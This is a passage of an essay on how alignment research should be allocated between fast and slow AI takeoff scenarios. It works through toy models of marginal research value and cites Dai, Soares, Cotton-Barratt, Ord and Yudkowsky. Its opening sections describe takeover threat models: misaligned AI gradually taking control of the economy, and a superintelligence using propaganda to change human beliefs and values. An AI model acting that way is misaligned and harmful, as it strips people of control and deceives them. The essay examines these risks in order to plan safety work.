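Dai doubts that property rights would hold in a world run by AI far more capable than human owners, even if many AI systems develop together and none takes over alone. People therefore might not be able to live off their property. He also expects alignment to make AI more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level systems are misaligned, aligned ones might never become competitive enough to replace them.

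Dai's other two reasons concern time. First, AI systems might take control of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but fast for people, which could leave people with a tiny share before they solve alignment. Second, superintelligence may arrive soon after human-level AI makes the difficulty of alignment obvious. It could use propaganda or clever arguments to change what people believe and value, and anyone without an equally capable aligned AI would have no defence.

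These reasons weaken Hanson's claim that early work is mainly insurance against foom. Several of Dai's problems could also arise in a takeoff that lasts years, which makes it harder to treat fast takeoffs as hopeless and slow ones as manageable.

Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, not on how long people spend. He thought people could therefore wait even if the change were fast, provided they got enough warning and could move resources quickly. Dai answered that researchers, unlike money, cannot be saved up. An alignment researcher who does something else today does not create an extra researcher for later. Funders can save, but Dai expects there to be plenty of money and too few qualified people once the danger is clear.

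Another reply in the same discussion argues for hedging. Suppose foom and a slower takeoff are equally likely, and the slower one would provide enough evidence to attract ten times as much funding. The reply concludes that people who are already worried should spend their money on foom, because more reluctant funders will pay for work on the slower takeoff.

### Research that takes time

If Hanson were right that total resources are what matters, a large enough effort could make up for a late start. One reader of Shlegeris's post on takeoff speeds argued that it could not, because research also takes calendar time. If takeoff lasts ten years and the necessary research takes eleven, even a slow takeoff leaves too little time, and adding people may not make the research finish sooner.

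Nate Soares gives a toy example in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the four long projects have to start within a year, but most of the remaining work can wait for two decades. Adding more people later cannot make up for starting the long projects late, even though they are only a tenth of the total work.

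It is unclear how much alignment research is like this. In the discussion of Dai's list, one commenter compared alignment research to inventing general relativity, which fifty Einsteins would not have done fifty times as fast. Another guessed from experience of software that output grows in proportion to time but only to the logarithm of the number of programmers, so going from 10 programmers to 1,000 would triple output. But the same commenter noted that independent teams do better when the problem needs a single breakthrough. If each team has a 1% chance of finding it, fifty teams together have a 39% chance.

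In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord calls this need for successive stages "serial depth". He accepts it as a reason to begin some research early, but he is less sure about it than about any other consideration he lists. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

AI labour could shorten some of the elapsed time. An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do 25 years of uninterrupted thinking in three months. That is still too long for a window of 2.4 months, and in a no-window world no such researcher would be available. AI is also less able to speed up human acceptance. The reader of Shlegeris's post points out that evolution and plate tectonics took decades to be generally accepted, and that every developer with enough computing power has to adopt a safety method, not just the people who invented it.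 Another reader replied that the idea that machine-learning systems can be biased became widely accepted in about five years. The response was that people agreed there was a problem long before they agreed on how to fix it.

Some research has to be done in sequence, which is a reason to start now whatever the speed of takeoff. It is also a reason to be less optimistic about fast takeoffs, since adding people today may not be enough to finish the sequence in time.

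### Where extra work adds most

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the scarcity argument into a model. The value of a little extra work on a scenario is proportional to

(probability of the scenario) × (relevance of work done now) / (total relevant work people will do).

The division reflects diminishing returns. If nobody knows how hard a problem is to within several factors of ten, each doubling of the work should add about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so the hundredth unit of work is worth about a hundredth as much as the first.

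Cotton-Barratt used the model to compare AI that arrives within two decades with AI that arrives in the five decades after that. In the median estimates of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the total work on it was a tenth as large. These medians make work on early arrival 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, times as valuable as work on late arrival. The individual estimates varied so much that combining the lowest for each quantity gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150.

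The difference between early arrival and fast takeoff matters most for how relevant present work will be. If AI comes soon, researchers have a better idea of what it will look like, so their present work should suit it better. A fast takeoff that involves a jump may make that work less relevant. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Cotton-Barratt, gives the example of a researcher who spends years making neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to use a completely different design. The 2015 model's reasoning about scarcity therefore applies directly to fast takeoff, but relevance has to be estimated again.

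An illustrative version for takeoff also has to include the chance of success. Let *L* be the total useful work people do in a given kind of world, *q* the chance that they succeed there, and *t* the carry-over of present work, relative to its carry-over in worlds with a window. Suppose each doubling of *L* multiplies the odds of success, *q*/(1 − *q*), by the same factor. A small amount of extra work now then raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to

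*q*(1 − *q*) × *t* / *L*.

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and close to zero when either is almost certain. Present work adds most in the kind of world where the whole expression, multiplied by that world's probability, is largest.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that no-window worlds have a probability of 25% and get one hundredth as much work as worlds with a window. Let *t* be the fraction of their usefulness that present techniques keep in a fast takeoff. If the chance of success is the same in both kinds of world, the relative value of present work is 0.25 × *t* in no-window worlds and 0.75 × 1/100 in worlds with a window. No-window worlds account for most of that value as long as *t* is above 0.03, so they would still be the better target if present techniques lost 95% of their usefulness in a fast takeoff.

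The answer changes if success is much less likely in worlds with no window for AI-assisted alignment. If the chance of success is 1% in those worlds and 50% elsewhere, *q*(1 − *q*) is about 0.01 in no-window worlds and 0.25 in the others. Carry-over then has to exceed 0.76, so present work would have to apply about three quarters as well after a fast takeoff as it does in a world with a window.

Later AI labour could also multiply the value of present work in worlds that have a window. For example, a reliable way to check AI-written research might make every automated researcher more useful. But a technique might be worth much less than it seems if companies would soon have invented it anyway, as Shlegeris expects of the simple versions of debate and adversarial training. The next table gives the carry-over that no-window worlds need under different assumptions.

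| Multiplier on present work in window worlds | Equal chance of success in both | 1% in no-window worlds, 50% in window worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (companies would have done most of it) | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 1 (no effect) | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 3 | 76 |

Values above 1 are effectively impossible, because they would require present work to apply better after a fast takeoff than in a world with time to adapt it. So step 4 is correct when AI multiplies present work tenfold and the odds are poor in worlds with no window for AI-assisted alignment, but with the same odds it is wrong when companies would have done the work anyway.

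Cotton-Barratt tested a similar extreme in a second model. He assumed that attention attracts more attention, so adding 1% to all past work on a problem leaves the total 1% larger at every later date. Under this assumption, work on the neglected scenario gains no extra value from the scarcity of future work. With the same group's median estimates, work on late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. He believed the truth lay between his two models.

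The multiplier varies by project, so the table doesn't give one answer for the whole field. A technique that needs no further development has a low multiplier, which favours aiming it at no-window worlds. A benchmark or research method that AI can build on has a high multiplier, which favours aiming it at worlds with a window.

### Two meanings of "hopeless"

People might call a no-window world hopeless because present work won't apply to the systems that arrive (a low *t* in the model), or because humanity will probably fail even with work that does apply (a low *q*). These reasons correspond roughly to the irrelevance and insufficiency that Collier and Harms argued about.

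A researcher can often raise carry-over by switching projects, for example to one that depends less on the inner workings of today's models. No individual can choose a better value of *q* in the same way, because the chance of success in a no-window world depends on how hard the problem is and on what everyone does.

Low carry-over also does less to reduce the value of working now if it affects everyone's work equally. Suppose people do 1,000 researcher-years of work before a fast takeoff and only 5% of it applies, leaving the equivalent of 50 useful years. An extra researcher-year then adds 0.05 useful years, or 0.1%, the same percentage as if all the work had applied. Under logarithmic returns only the percentage matters, so poor carry-over across the whole field lowers the odds of success but doesn't reduce how much an extra year improves them. The thresholds in the table hold *L* fixed,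 so they describe a project that carries over worse than the other work available in the same world.

That result can't hold when a project's useful contribution falls to zero, because such a project is worthless however little anyone else has done. The result also assumes logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt warns that his models depend heavily on this assumption.

A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked whether their advice depends on how hard alignment is, and referred to an S-shaped curve of success against work. On such a curve, extra work achieves little at the bottom, where success is a long way off, and most in the middle. If a fast takeoff makes the odds of success so low that humanity is at the bottom, extra work might be wasted.

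Cotton-Barratt replied that this calls for only a modest adjustment. None of the arguments about the difficulty of alignment seemed robust to him, so he thought people should allow for a broad range of possibilities. He found the S-shaped curve plausible if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that 1, 10 and 100 units of work are equally spaced. But an extra unit then covers much more of the axis on the left of the graph than further right, so it probably has more effect towards the left than in the middle. Someone would need to understand the problem very well, and have good reason to trust that understanding, to expect an S-shape on an ordinary axis.

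For example, suppose the chance of success is *L*/(*L* + 100), where *L* is the units of work done. One unit gives a chance of about 1%, and 100 units give 50%. A second unit adds almost a full percentage point, while a 101st adds only a quarter of a point. Extra work is therefore nearly four times as valuable when the chance is 1% as when it is 50%, even though the curve looks almost flat at 1% when work is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

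The 0.76 threshold uses the same odds and amounts of work. No-window worlds keep a nearly fourfold advantage per unit of useful work, but they are only a third as likely, which reduces the advantage to about 1.3. So a world with a 1% chance of success is not necessarily a bad target if the chance is low only because people have done so little.

The case for aiming present work at no-window worlds is weaker if the odds of success are low because the problem is extremely hard. With a 0.01% chance of success in those worlds and everything else unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.76 to 75. Someone sure of that estimate should not aim present work at those worlds, but few people can be sure. If there is a 90% chance that the odds are 0.01% and a 10% chance that they are 10%, the threshold falls back to about 0.8. Nearly all the expected value comes from the possibility that the problem is easier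 than it looks, which is why Cotton-Barratt's broad range of difficulties matters so much.

Yudkowsky thinks humanity's chances of survival are close to zero, and suggests valuing work by how much it helps humanity "die with dignity". He measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity whatever the odds were before. But the expected number of lives saved by doubling the odds depends heavily on the starting odds. Doubling them raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, a 1% chance to about 2%, and a 0.01% chance to 0.02%.

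Yudkowsky writes that he worked hardest when he thought survival was about as likely as not, because effort made more difference then, and that he has since allowed himself to work a little less. His log-odds scale is meant to keep people honest and motivated when directly counting lives saved would discourage them. He also thinks that if unexpected luck makes alignment easier, people can use it only if they have kept making serious efforts. The log-odds view is therefore a reason to continue useful work in a bad situation, but it does not show that work is equally valuable in every future.

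Yudkowsky also argues against step 4. People sometimes choose a plan that depends on an unlikely assumption because they think everyone is doomed if it is false. He objects that they rarely stop at one. They assume away each new unpleasant fact, and the world they are planning for becomes steadily less likely. After five independent assumptions that each have an even chance of being true, its probability is about 3%. A researcher who ignores fast takeoff because present work is hopeless there could easily go on to ignore deceptive models, uncooperative companies and shortages of time for the same reason.

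One online commenter defends betting on slow takeoff with a calculation. Suppose slow takeoff is 80% likely. One strategy works half the time in a slow takeoff and never in a fast one, so its overall chance of success is 40%. Another works 5% of the time in either. The commenter would choose the first, and if humanity could follow only one strategy, that would clearly be right. But most people choosing what to work on are adding to an existing effort. Once thousands of people are pursuing the first strategy, one more person may do less good by joining them than by working on the second.

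### Choosing a project and choosing a strategy

Cotton-Barratt and Ord allow technical researchers to assume a fast takeoff, but not people who choose a strategy. A researcher choosing between two alignment techniques has little effect on takeoff speed, so it makes sense to take the speed as given and ask where each technique would do the most good. But someone deciding whether to support limits on automated research would, by making the same assumption, overlook the main benefit of those limits, which is a slower takeoff.

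In the illustrative numbers, the chance of success is 1% without a window and 50% with one, so moving one percentage point of probability from no-window worlds to window worlds raises the overall chance of success by 0.49 points. On the simple curve, doubling the useful work available in no-window worlds would raise it by only about 0.24 points, because those worlds have a probability of 25%. Making a slower takeoff one percentage point more likely could therefore do about twice as much good as doubling the preparation for a fast one.

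Changing the speed of takeoff gains nothing if people are as likely to succeed in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. So poor odds of success in a fast takeoff weaken the case for technical work on that scenario but strengthen the case for preventing it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example in which the two kinds of reasoning lead to opposite advice. AI modelled on the brain might be much harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design, which is a good reason to avoid brain-like AI if takeoff will be fast. But an opaque design might also make it harder for the AI to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They think a slow takeoff is so much better that people should perhaps prefer the brain-like design.

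Suppose such a design reduced the chance of success in no-window worlds from 1% to zero, and reduced the probability of those worlds from 25% to 20%. If it made no difference in the rest, the overall chance of success would rise from about 38% to 40%. Someone who had assumed a fast takeoff would see only the loss. (If the design also made alignment harder in slow takeoffs, the gain could easily disappear.)

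They worry for similar reasons about how people publicise the danger. Safety researchers study self-improving AI because it could cause a fast takeoff, but stressing how powerful it would be might encourage somebody to build it. Technical projects can have the same side effect. If a safety technique also speeds up AI research, its developers are making a strategic choice, even unintentionally, and should consider its effect on takeoff speed.

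Extra time may be worth less than the illustrative numbers suggest. One reader, commenting on *a note about differential technological development*, considers the period from when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to human-level AI until strong superintelligence arrives. The reader guesses that each doubling of that period could be worth roughly 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future, so stretching it from two years to eight would be worth 1 to 2%. This is a personal impression, but it is a reason not to treat a slower takeoff as a solution in itself. The reader adds that keeping the systems in use close to the best that is technically possible might lengthen the period, presumably because it leaves less room for a sudden advance.

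### What a mixed portfolio needs

None of these arguments supports devoting all present work to one kind of world. As people do more work for no-window worlds, *L* rises there and the next unit of work is worth less. Suppose a project for no-window worlds has a carry-over of 0.5 and needs 0.3 to be the better choice, as in the tenfold case with equal odds. If those odds stay the same, its advantage ends once the useful work for no-window worlds has grown by two thirds. Further work should then go to worlds with a window.

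Cotton-Barratt recommends separate efforts for different scenarios rather than one strategy for all of them. A project for scenarios where takeoff leaves no time for AI-assisted alignment has to be nearly complete beforehand. It may have to make assumptions about the AI that arrives and solve some cases well rather than aim for a general solution. A project for scenarios that do leave time can be unfinished, as long as people and AI systems can build on it. Judging both by the same standard would mean rejecting good projects of each kind.

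Much of the insurance will look useless afterwards. In the illustrative model, there is a 75% chance that the window exists and projects designed for its absence are unnecessary. Cotton-Barratt noticed the same problem with preparing for AI to arrive early. He suspected that people would do too little of this work, because it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on something that will probably seem a waste of time in retrospect. He also worried that a large effort might look like a prediction that AI was coming soon, and lose credibility when it didn't. Funders can reduce both problems by saying from the start that they are paying for insurance.

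The portfolio also needs work that takes years to produce results. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord estimated that specific research done decades early might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an effort that attracts more people or changes the field's direction might be worth ten times as much. People can apply general resources such as money, skills and political influence to whatever problem turns out to matter. But if takeoff is too fast, nobody has time to convert these resources into research after it begins. In that case, training students helps only if they finish useful work before takeoff.

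In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord applies similar reasoning to the date of transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks professionals already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started planning as if it will happen. They could then neglect new research fields, organisations and foundational research, which may take a decade to produce results.

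In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he still recommended that governments build institutions, treaties and technical approaches that may need many years. A commenter on *broad timelines* agrees that people should be very uncertain about dates but thinks most people should focus on short timelines anyway. The counterargument the commenter takes most seriously is that much of the work should go into improving futures in which AI does not take over, and that this work may achieve more if AI arrives later.

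Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that the dates a person should prepare for depend on what they have to offer. It compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and predicts a faster takeoff if automation comes early. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may do the most good by preparing for the early dates, when few others will be ready. Funders may do more good by focusing on dates around 2035, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A slower takeoff would also give funders more time to pay for research by AI systems that people can control, and money can buy far more of that work than work by human experts.

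Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which the model leaves out. It roughly estimates that this future would be 30 to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. If worlds with a window had the same advantage over worlds without one, the 0.76 threshold would rise to between about 1 and 1.1, which is just too high to meet. The researchers admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed their ranking.

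Because these estimates are so fragile, some of the portfolio should go towards improving them. Researchers could test how well a technique still works when the model design changes, which would give evidence about *t*. They could also record which safety problems companies fix without outside help, which would give evidence about the multiplier. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues' estimates differed enough that replacing one person's with another's could reverse the recommendation, and he thought they might narrow the gap by comparing their reasons.
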